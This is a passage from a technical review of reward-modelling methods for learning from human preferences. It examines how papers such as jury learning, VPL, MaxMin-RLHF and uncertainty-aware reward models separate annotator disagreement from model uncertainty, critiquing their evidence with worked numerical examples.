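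### Learning from the strength of preferences

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance model in two ways. The first was to use the strength of each preference, which binary labels discard. In their model, an annotator calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a significant preference if the difference is above 1.5. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted shares of each label and the annotators' actual shares.

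Suppose two comments on a poem have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts ties from 38% of annotators and a significant preference from 7% in each direction. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts ties from 13% and a significant preference from 31% in each direction. Annotators forced to choose one comment would split evenly in both cases. Graded labels can therefore distinguish weak preferences from strong opposing ones, although an annotator who gives strong verdicts at random would still look like part of a divided population.

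The second change concerned independence. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model draws the scores of the two responses separately, as if a different person had judged each one. In reality, the same annotator judges both, and someone who dislikes long answers will mark down both if both are long. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two scores, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

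Suppose the scores for two long answers each have a standard deviation of 3 because people disagree about length, and one answer has a mean 1 point higher because it is clearer. If the correlation between the scores is 0.9, about 77% of annotators prefer the clearer answer. A model that assumes independence predicts only 59%. To fit the labels without changing the means, it would have to reduce both standard deviations to about 0.95, and its output would no longer show most of the disagreement about long answers.

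The artificial test of distributional preference learning has the same problem. For the alternatives 0.9 and 1.0, the hidden coin toss makes the scores either both high or both zero. People prefer 1.0 when the scores are high and choose at random when they are zero, so 1.0 wins 75% of the time. Drawing the two scores independently from the correct distributions gives 62.5%.

Zhang and colleagues set the correlation for each pair to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose by testing. The share of ties is a rough substitute for the true correlation, because annotators may call no ties between two long answers if one is clearly better, even though their opinions of the two are strongly correlated. The correlation is used only during training. At test time, a pair counts as more likely to be contested if the means are close together and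 the spreads are wide.

They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measure disagreement by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. This product is 0.25 if annotators split evenly between 1 and 5, but 0.04 if all five scores are equally common.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
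|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, independent scores and binary labels | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy is measured against every annotator's label, so no model can reach 1 when annotators disagree. The model trained on graded labels was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and much better at finding contested pairs.

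Even so, an AUROC of 0.615 is modest. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are substantially contested. If the detector's values follow normal distributions with equal variance for contested and other pairs, only about 20% of the tenth it rates most likely to be contested would actually be contested. The test sets are also small. If contested pairs are as common there as in the full datasets, the MultiPref test set has about 55 of them and the HelpSteer2 test set about 75, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04. The difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is far too small to matter.

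The comparison may also be unfair to the earlier method. Its accuracy of 53.3% on MultiPref is close to chance, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model reached 68.4% on helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. This suggests something went wrong in training the baseline. Because the new model changes both the labels and the treatment of correlation, the results also don't show which change helped.

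Zhang and colleagues then used the five-score classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. They judged that eight were underspecified and 21 (42%) involved a conflict between complying and refusing, compared with 4–5% of the diverging pairs they had sampled earlier. The classifier seems to have found prompts likely to divide people, but the researchers judged the prompts themselves and did not ask annotators for their preferences.

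### Two thresholds to fix the scale

When a model learns from binary labels alone, the scale of its predicted standard deviations is arbitrary. If two responses have mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the first wins with probability 0.76. Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves this probability unchanged, because the gap between the means and the standard deviation of the difference both grow tenfold. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* calls this the non-identifiability of the Gaussian reward model.

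A common scale factor would not change which responses have the widest spread. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale factor without affecting any predicted label. Binary labels alone therefore can't show that one prompt is more divisive than another. Such comparisons depend on the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues' graded labels set a scale because the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 stay fixed. In the example with equal means, tripling the spread raised the predicted share of significant preferences from 7% to 31% in each direction.

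*Variance-aware Reward Modeling* sets the scale with two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, which apply to single responses. If a response passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ is the matching point on the standard normal distribution, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. The matching points on the standard normal distribution are about 1 and −1, so the standard deviation is $2/2 = 1$ and the mean is $-1 + 1 = 0$. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, the response would pass with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31. A single threshold is not enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation, since a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 also passes −1 with probability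 0.84.

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated three sets with AI. One came from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the other two from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored each response on six qualities, including factual correctness and completeness. The researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores. They then trained reward models on these labels together with soft preference labels, and compared them with Bradley-Terry and plain Gaussian models trained on the soft labels alone.

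The table shows accuracy on two test sets, first RewardBench and then PPE-P, which measures agreement with human preferences. The first column gives the training data and number of parameters.

| Training data and size | Bradley-Terry | Plain Gaussian | With Skywork labels | With DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 / 55.6 | 48.1 / 56.8 | 67.0 / 56.8 | 55.6 / 56.2 | 58.6 / 55.7 |
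| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 / 60.4 | 78.3 / 60.9 | 82.9 / 61.3 | 80.7 / 60.5 | 83.1 / 61.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 / 57.3 | 68.7 / 56.3 | 74.9 / 57.4 | 73.5 / 56.7 | 72.7 / 56.9 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 / 60.4 | 88.2 / 60.4 | 88.0 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 61.8 | 87.6 / 61.3 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 / 59.0 | 65.7 / 58.0 | 71.6 / 60.2 | 70.0 / 58.3 | 71.5 / 59.0 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 / 57.5 | 70.6 / 57.8 | 71.7 / 58.8 | 71.7 / 58.2 | 70.3 / 58.4 |

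Threshold labels greatly improved accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on MultiPref. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On RewardBench, the plain 8-billion-parameter Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 beat two of the three versions that used threshold labels. On PPE-P, no version in the table beat the Bradley-Terry model by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The gains may come mostly from the extra information in the threshold labels rather than from fixing the scale. Skywork-Reward-V2, which supplied some of those labels, scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, and the Bradley-Terry and plain Gaussian models were trained without its judgements. A fairer comparison would also train a Bradley-Terry model on the quality labels. Copying the labeller can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's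 labels scored 88.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself scored 86.1%. But the plain Gaussian model had already reached 88.2% without those labels.

The threshold labels also don't meet the condition for the spread to measure disagreement. The probability of passing a threshold has to equal the share of people who would rate the response above it, but in the experiments each response gets one verdict from one AI source. Skywork-Reward-V2 always gives the same response the same score, so a flexible enough network could fit its threshold labels best with a spread near zero. Any spread learned from these labels reflects how hard the verdict is to predict from the text, which is closer to model uncertainty than to human disagreement.

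The paper compares the predicted spread with known true values only in a simulation, where the method recovers both the mean and the standard deviation well. The simulation draws each threshold label at random from the response's true distribution, so it meets the condition that the real labels do not meet. On real data, the researchers did not compare the spread with how much annotators disagreed. They discarded pairs with an even split, which are among the most contested, and the preferences in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models instead of people.

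They report that threshold labels weaken the correlation between a response's mean and its spread, and they interpret this as separating quality from uncertainty. But random spreads would also be uncorrelated with the mean, so a weaker correlation alone doesn't show that the spread measures uncertainty.

### Sets of reward functions that vote like annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a small set of complete reward functions. Each function scores every response and votes for the higher-scoring one of a pair. The set is pairwise calibrated if the share of votes for a response always matches the share of annotators who prefer it. With weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1, the predicted share is

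$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if function $j$ scores $A$ higher and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this share and the annotators' actual share.

If 60% of annotators prefer the encouraging comment on the poem, three of five equally weighted functions should score it higher than the alternative. A different three might form the majority on the next pair. Because each function scores both responses, the method doesn't have to assume that the two responses' scores are independent. One function can consistently give long answers higher scores, while another does the same for short ones.

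The reward functions may not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues train them on soft labels without annotator identifiers, and acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same soft labels. Every function in a perfectly calibrated set can therefore rank a response second even though half the population ranks it last.

The method also assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference between any two responses, so it treats all variation in the labels as persistent disagreement. If annotators answered at random, a calibrated set would represent them as two groups with fixed, opposing preferences.

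A small set of functions can be accurate enough. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error for a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, it is at most 0.01. But nobody observes the annotators' complete preferences, so we can't build the set this way. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with all the soft labels known, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

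They therefore add functions one at a time. The first is trained on the soft labels, and each later one on the remaining error. If the soft label for the encouraging comment is 0.6 and the first function votes for it, the remaining error is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, which pushes the second function towards the blunt comment. After each addition, they recalculate every function's weight.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight functions from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. They compared each set with the lowest error possible for a single function that assigns the whole vote to one response in every pair. For a pair split 60–40, that error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Sets of two to four functions had lower error than this limit on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

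That limit is easy to beat where disagreement is common. Let $m$ be the share of annotators in the majority on a pair. The best single function has an error of $(1-m)^2$, which exceeds the error from always predicting an even split, $(m-0.5)^2$, by $0.75 - m$. The average majority share is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so two functions that always make opposite predictions would beat the limit on average in both datasets without learning anything about the annotators.

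An even split would not beat the limit on PersonalLLM (76%) or the Reddit summaries (84%), so those results are better evidence that the sets learned something. Only the Reddit labels come from people. A stronger test would compare the sets with a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. Such a model can predict a 60–40 split with a single reward function.

The researchers also checked that the functions differ from one another by having them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but least for the Reddit summaries. Functions must differ to represent disagreement, but functions with random errors would differ too, so the soft labels are still the better test of whether the functions represent disagreement.

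A split between the members of a pairwise calibrated set predicts disagreement among annotators, whereas a split in an ordinary ensemble is used to measure the model's ignorance. If annotators split 60–40, the members of an ordinary ensemble should all come to predict 0.6 as labels accumulate, but the members of a calibrated set should still split 60–40 even after unlimited labels.

With limited data, the members of a calibrated set may also split on an unfamiliar prompt because none of them has learned what people prefer there. A developer can't detect this from the vote alone, but could train several calibrated sets on resampled data and compare their vote shares. If every set splits 60–40, the prediction is at least stable. If some sets split 90–10 and others 30–70, the developer needs more labels before treating the split as human disagreement.

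## Experiments that use annotator identity: learning who prefers what

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of reward functions that predict how many people prefer each response, but not which people. If a dataset has an identifier for each annotator, researchers can also check whether the person who wanted a blunt comment on one poem wanted one on the next. Unlike anonymous choices between two responses, choices linked to annotators can reveal persistent disagreement even if nobody answers the same question twice.

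### What one person's labels have in common

Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one annotator's labels for two different pairs of responses, each coded 1 or 0, and let $q_1(Z)$ and $q_2(Z)$ be the probabilities that annotator $Z$ answers 1. If the two labels are independent given the annotator, then across annotators

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(q_1(Z), q_2(Z)\big).$$

If annotators differed only by chance, everyone would have the same two probabilities and the covariance would be 0. Any other value means that annotators have stable differences on both pairs. The covariance gives only a minimum for the size of these differences, because its magnitude can't exceed the geometric mean of the persistent disagreement on the two pairs. To estimate their actual size, researchers need a model of how tastes carry over from one question to another.

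The simplest such model has two types of annotator. Suppose 60% prefer encouraging comments on poems and 40% prefer blunt ones, and each label matches the annotator's type 80% of the time. Then 56% of all labels favour encouragement. Two labels from different annotators agree 51% of the time, but two labels from the same annotator, on different poems, agree 68% of the time. The variance due to persistent disagreement is half the difference between these rates, or 0.086. The rest of a label's variance, 0.16, is noise.

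The same model can identify a new annotator's type. After one label for the encouraging comment, the probability that this person belongs to the first type is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.86,$$

and after three such labels it is 0.99.

| Encouraging labels from this person | Probability of the first type | Ignorance about this person | Noise | Persistent disagreement in the population |
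|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.086 | 0.16 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.086 |

At first, the model's uncertainty about the new annotator's preferences equals the disagreement in the population, because the only information available is that the annotator belongs to that population. Three labels remove nearly all of this uncertainty, but the population is still split 60 to 40.

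These figures depend on the assumption that people's tastes carry over from one topic to another. If people's tastes in comments on poems were unrelated to their tastes in comments on job applications, their labels on the two topics would be uncorrelated. A two-type model fitted to one label per person on each topic would then count all the stable disagreement as noise. Conversely, as with repeat labels, a mood that lasts through a session will look like a stable taste, so researchers should compare labels from different sessions.

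### Predicting each annotator's answer

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trained a network to predict how individual annotators would rate the toxicity of social media comments. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments in the dataset from 0 to 4, and each of the 17,280 annotators rated at least 20 comments. The ratings apply to single comments, but a reward model could use the same design to predict each annotator's score for a response.

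The network takes in embeddings of the comment, the annotator, and the annotator's groups, such as gender and political affiliation. Training adjusts the annotator's embedding to fit that person's ratings, much as a film recommendation system learns a viewer's taste. A user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 12 matching annotators and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

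On 5,000 comments that were not in the training data, the predictions differed from each annotator's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, and 0.81 for a version of the network that was given annotators' groups but not their identities. Most of the improvement over the standard classifier therefore came from information about individual annotators.

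Some of the improvement from using annotator identity may reflect how people use the rating scale. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding a fixed offset for each annotator made predictions of individual ratings far more accurate. These offsets cancel when the same person compares two responses, so identity may improve predictions of preference labels less.

In jury learning, the spread of predicted ratings across annotators represents persistent disagreement. This spread tends to be too small when there are few labels per person. Suppose the model has one label from each annotator in the poem example. Its best prediction is that people who chose encouragement will choose it next time with probability 0.71, and the others with probability 0.36. The variance of these predictions is 0.030, about a third of the true persistent disagreement of 0.086. The other two thirds is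 the model's uncertainty about each person's preferences, which a single prediction per person can't show.

Gordon and colleagues measure uncertainty by the share of sampled juries that reach a different verdict. This share depends on jury size, so it doesn't measure model uncertainty. If 60% of eligible annotators would call a comment toxic, about 67% of 12-person juries will have a majority for "toxic", compared with about 98% of 120-person juries. To measure model uncertainty, a developer could compare the predictions that members of an ensemble make for the same annotator.

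The choice of jury matters most for comments that annotators disagree about. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed changed the standard classifier's decision on an average of 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators had disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

### Inferring a hidden variable from a few labels

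Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed a method that can adapt to people who did not label any training data. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents a user's taste by a hidden variable $z$, which is a list of numbers. A network called the encoder reads a few of the user's labeled pairs, $D_u$, and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so it can rank the same responses differently for different users. Training maximises

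$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's labels. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, a standard normal distribution that represents the whole population.

VPL represents persistent disagreement as the variation in rewards when $z$ is drawn from the prior, and uncertainty about a particular user as the variation when $z$ is drawn from that user's distribution. The randomness that remains in a label when $z$ is fixed is noise. However, the uncertainty about a user covers only their preferences. A reward model trained on few medical prompts may score medical answers badly even when the user's $z$ is known exactly.

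The width of a user's distribution is also hard to trust. The first term is highest when all the probability is on the best value of $z$, so only the penalty keeps the distribution wide. If $\beta$ is very small, the distribution can be narrow even for a user who has given only one label.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two types of simulated user, which they created from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. One type always prefers the more helpful response, and the other always prefers the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two types disagree. With reward models based on GPT-2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted 49.8% of labels correctly and VPL predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%.

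The two user types in this test disagree on every pair and make no labeling errors. One label would therefore identify a user's type if the model could tell which response was more helpful and which was more honest. VPL's remaining errors may come more from misjudging the responses than from uncertainty about the user's type.

Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the labels that the encoder reads at test time. When they reversed 25% of labels, VPL still beat the earlier methods, and it did better with more labels from the user. We would expect this with two opposite types of user, because if a quarter of labels are wrong, the majority of three labels points to the right type 84% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 93% of the time. When they reversed half the labels, the labels contained no information about the user, and VPL did no better than the Bradley-Terry model.

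Some evidence suggests that the user's distribution indicates what the model doesn't know. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this distribution to choose the questions whose answers would reveal the most about $z$. The robots reached the same performance with half as many questions.

### When the model ignores the hidden variable

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often fails to learn anything about users. The encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone and the reward model ignores $z$, a failure called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim suggest that this happens because a user's tastes are hard to extract from noisy labels on long texts, while the reward model can already predict many labels from the responses alone. Using the prior for every user also avoids the penalty.

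Collapse makes disagreement look like noise. In the poem example, a collapsed model would give every annotator a 0.56 probability of choosing encouragement. Its rewards wouldn't depend on $z$, so its estimates of both persistent disagreement and ignorance about the user would be 0, and all the variance in the labels would count as noise.

Kim and Kim detected collapse by counting active units, the numbers in $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between users. They compared VPL with their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on UltraFeedback users of two or four types. The table gives accuracy, with the share of active units in brackets, for a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.000003.

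| User types and model size | Bradley-Terry | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

With four types, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights tested. With two types, about 90% of its units were active at the weight in the table, but it was barely more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. A high share of active units rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't show that $z$ has captured people's tastes.

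SPL creates an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's labels. An extra penalty pushes the means of $z$ for the user and the opposite towards opposite signs and keeps their variances similar. SPL also allows distributions that aren't normal, and lets the reward model adjust how much influence $z$ has. It was more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model by 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points with four types, but only by about 1 point with two.

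If everyone has the same tastes or answers at random, a user's labels contain no information about $z$, so collapse to the prior is the right outcome. SPL's extra penalty discourages this collapse, so the method might find types in noise. A good check would be to shuffle the annotator identifiers, which breaks the link between one person's labels. The estimate of persistent disagreement should then fall to about zero.

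Kim and Kim chose penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, which are so small that training barely penalizes a narrow distribution. The accuracy results therefore don't show whether the distribution's width measures the model's uncertainty. They also simulated their users from GPT-4's scores, so a test user is a new set of labels from one of the same two or four types.

### Mixtures of a few reward functions

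Some methods use a small number of shared reward functions instead of a continuous hidden variable. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a mixture of such functions by expectation-maximisation. In its standard form, this algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses the current reward functions to calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, as in the poem example. It then retrains the functions, weighting each annotator's labels by these probabilities. If an annotator is 86% likely to be of the first type, their labels have a weight of 0.86 in training the first function and 0.14 in training the second.

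In a mixture, the differences between the reward functions and the share of people who follow each one represent persistent disagreement, and uncertainty about a person's type represents ignorance. This separation depends on having enough functions. If two functions have to represent three types of people, stable differences within a merged group will look like noise.

*PAL* (2024) lets users fall between types. The model places $K$ prototypes and all the responses in the same space. Each user has an ideal point, a weighted average of the prototypes, and the model predicts that they will prefer the response closer to that point. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 describe someone with mixed tastes, not someone who is 70% likely to belong to the first type. The spread of ideal points across users represents disagreement. However, the training algorithm fits only one set of weights per user, so the output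 doesn't show whether those weights were fitted to three labels or 300.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward function can't represent diverse preferences, then train the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the types. *MPO* (2025), a paper about combining models aligned with different preferences, describes this MaxMin objective as giving priority to the worst-performing reward. Suppose one comment on a poem has a reward of 3 for the first type and 0 for the second, while another has a reward of 1 for both. If 60% of users are the first type and 40% are the second, the first comment has the higher average reward, 1.8 compared with 1, but the MaxMin objective favours the second comment. It would still do so if the second type were only 1% of users.

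Mistaking noise for disagreement is especially harmful with this objective. If one of the reward functions fits the labels of a few careless annotators, the language model may be trained to satisfy preferences that nobody holds.

### Confidence intervals when annotators differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for rewards when some annotators are more reliable than others. They assume that everyone has the same reward function, and that an annotator with traits $t$, such as age and education, prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

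$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(c(t)\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big).$$

They call $c(t)$ the annotator's rationality. An annotator with a large positive value nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, one with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative value tends to pick the response with the lower reward.

This model treats differences in taste as differences in reliability. If the two types in the poem example had different traits, it could fit their labels by giving the encouraging comment a reward 1 point higher and setting $c$ to 1.39 for the first type and −1.39 for the second. The 40% who want blunt comments would then appear irrational. If traits didn't predict type, everyone would appear to be an unreliable judge with a slight preference for encouragement.

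The reward is linear in a frozen language model's embedding, as in a Bayesian linear head. The reward's confidence interval widens to account for uncertainty in $c$, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The interval therefore measures uncertainty about the shared reward, and with enough comparisons it would shrink toward zero even if people still disagreed. In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600.

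Liu and colleagues ran a test with real people, using 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM, which has 1,500 participants. They estimated, for example, that fluent English raised rationality by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.014. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all comparisons as independent even though each person contributed about 28. If each person's comparisons all gave the same information about a trait's effect, the interval should be about five times as wide and would include zero. Annotator identifiers would allow a correction for this even if the reward model didn't use them.

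The intervals for the difference between two rewards may instead be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two estimated rewards as if their errors were independent. As in *RewardUQ*, errors shared by both responses therefore don't cancel. In their two examples, both intervals are about 2.3 points wide, although one pair of answers has nearly equal rewards and the other has a gap of about 1.5 points. This suggests that much of the width comes from these shared errors.

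In best-of-N sampling, they selected responses by the lower end of each reward's interval instead of by the estimate. A separate reward model gave the selected responses a higher average score in 17 of 20 comparisons. That reward model also gives a single score per response, so the test doesn't show whether the choices suited people with different tastes.

### New users and people who fit no type

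None of these experiments shows how well a reward model can learn the tastes of real people absent from its training data. Poddar and colleagues explained in 2024 that they simulated users because realistic preference data from diverse people did not yet exist at scale. Gordon and colleagues used real annotators, but tested the network on new comments, not new people. For someone with no ratings, the network would have to rely on demographic traits such as age and gender. The closest available estimate of its error for such a person is 0.81 points, the error of the version without annotator identities.

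To test a personalised reward model on new people, researchers could leave some annotators out of training, infer each one's tastes from a few labels, and predict the rest of that person's labels. The number of labels needed depends on the questions. Three are enough in the poem example because the two types of annotator disagree about every poem. If the types disagreed on only one pair in five, it would take 15 labels on average to get three informative ones.

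More labels don't help if the person fits none of the model's types. Suppose an annotator in the poem example chooses at random. There is a one in four chance that their first three labels all match, in which case the model will give one type a probability of about 98% or more. After 100 labels, the probability will be above 99% for one type or the other about three quarters of the time. Even a split of 52 to 48 is enough, because the model assumes that everyone favours one kind of comment 80% of the time, and 52 to 48 fits one type far better than the other. Adding a third type that answers at random, or estimating each person's consistency, would fix this error. The model would still need to let tastes vary by topic to represent someone who likes encouragement about poems and bluntness about code.

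Learning individual tastes also raises a privacy problem. Gordon and colleagues warn that details such as sexual orientation may be useful for assembling a diverse jury but could leak if an attacker links the data to other records. The data would still pose a risk without those details, because a model of each annotator can predict that person's opinion on comments they have never rated. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about the risk and using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. That limit would make it harder to learn an individual's tastes from a few labels.

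## Experiments that estimate both quantities, and tests of whether they separate

Some reward models estimate both disagreement among people and the model's own uncertainty, with or without data identifying the annotators. To show that a model separates the two, researchers have to check that each estimate responds to its own source of uncertainty and not to the other.

### A variance head and an ensemble

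Lou and colleagues built their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) by adding a new output layer to existing reward models with 8 billion parameters. The layer scores a response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute $i$ it outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labeled scores $R_i$, which apart from a constant is

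$$L = \sum_i \left[\log s_i + \frac{(R_i - \mu_i)^2}{2 s_i^2}\right].$$

Lou and colleagues estimated aleatoric uncertainty as the sum of the variances $s_i^2$. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of three such models and used the largest gap between the members' rewards for the same response.

Whether the variance measures human disagreement depends on the scores used in training. The scores came from HelpSteer2, but the paper doesn't say whether they were individual ratings or averages over annotators. They were probably averages, because the individual ratings became public only with the study by Zhang and colleagues.

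If the scores were averages, the variance head can't have learned how much annotators disagree. Suppose half of all annotators would rate a response 1 for helpfulness and the other half would rate it 5. Individual ratings then have a variance of 4, but averages of four ratings have a variance of 1, and averages of 100 ratings have a variance of 0.04. The more annotators rated each response, the less disagreement the head would predict, even though annotators disagreed just as much. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on every annotator's label.

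As in distributional preference learning, the variance can also include model uncertainty. For responses that the network can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when $s_i^2$ equals the average squared distance between the scores and the predicted mean $\mu_i$, so $s_i^2$ includes any error in that mean.

Lou and colleagues tested their estimates of model uncertainty and human disagreement on multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 21,343 × 39,414, which they assumed would be unfamiliar to the model. Both estimates were higher on these problems than on samples from HelpSteer2. The paper lists three arithmetic examples, all with correct answers. Annotators with a calculator would have no reason to disagree about these, so a developer would be wrong to read the larger variance as a sign of disagreement.

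Some increase in predicted variance on arithmetic is reasonable. A model that can't judge an input should predict a typical amount of disagreement, and the HelpSteer2 samples should have lower variance than average because their scores were consistent. The test doesn't show whether the variance on arithmetic exceeded the typical level.

The gap between ensemble members may also mix model uncertainty with human disagreement. URM draws attribute scores from the predicted distributions before combining them into a reward. If the ensemble compares these random draws instead of the means, the highest and lowest rewards from three identical members will differ by 1.7 points on average when each member's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The paper's alternative measure, the largest variance predicted by any member, combines both sources by design.

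Lou and colleagues also trained a version of URM that draws a score $\mu_i + \alpha s_i$, with $\alpha$ from a standard normal distribution, and minimises its squared distance from the label. Averaged over the draws, this loss is

$$(\mu_i - R_i)^2 + s_i^2,$$

which always falls as $s_i$ shrinks, however much the labels vary. As they point out, the spread then can't measure variation in preferences, and in practice it became very small. Yet this version was the more accurate one on RewardBench, at 92.9% compared with 91.7% for the likelihood version when both started from the same Skywork reward model. The model's best accuracy therefore comes from a version without a usable estimate of disagreement. For the uncertainty tests, Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version.

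### One overlap measure for both sources

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also give each response a mean and a standard deviation, but they learn both from ordinary binary labels. They compute the probability of preferring one response by averaging the logistic function of the score gap over the gap's normal distribution. When the model's ranking matches the label, a wider distribution would make the label less probable, so training narrows it. When the ranking contradicts the label, training widens the distribution, whether the annotators were divided or the model was mistaken.

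Instead of using the standard deviation as the uncertainty, Sun and colleagues measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. For two normal distributions, their measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. The average coefficient is the response's uncertainty. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor leaves the coefficient unchanged, so a common arbitrary scale, a problem for Gaussian reward models trained on binary labels, does no harm here.

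However, the overlap depends on the means as well as the spreads. Two responses with means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 have an overlap of 0.61. Tripling both standard deviations raises it to 0.95, but so does narrowing the gap between the means to 0.67 points. A response of average quality can therefore look uncertain just because many others have similar scores. The overlap can also fall as a response becomes more divisive. Two responses with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1, but if one of the standard deviations rises to 3, the overlap drops to 0.77.

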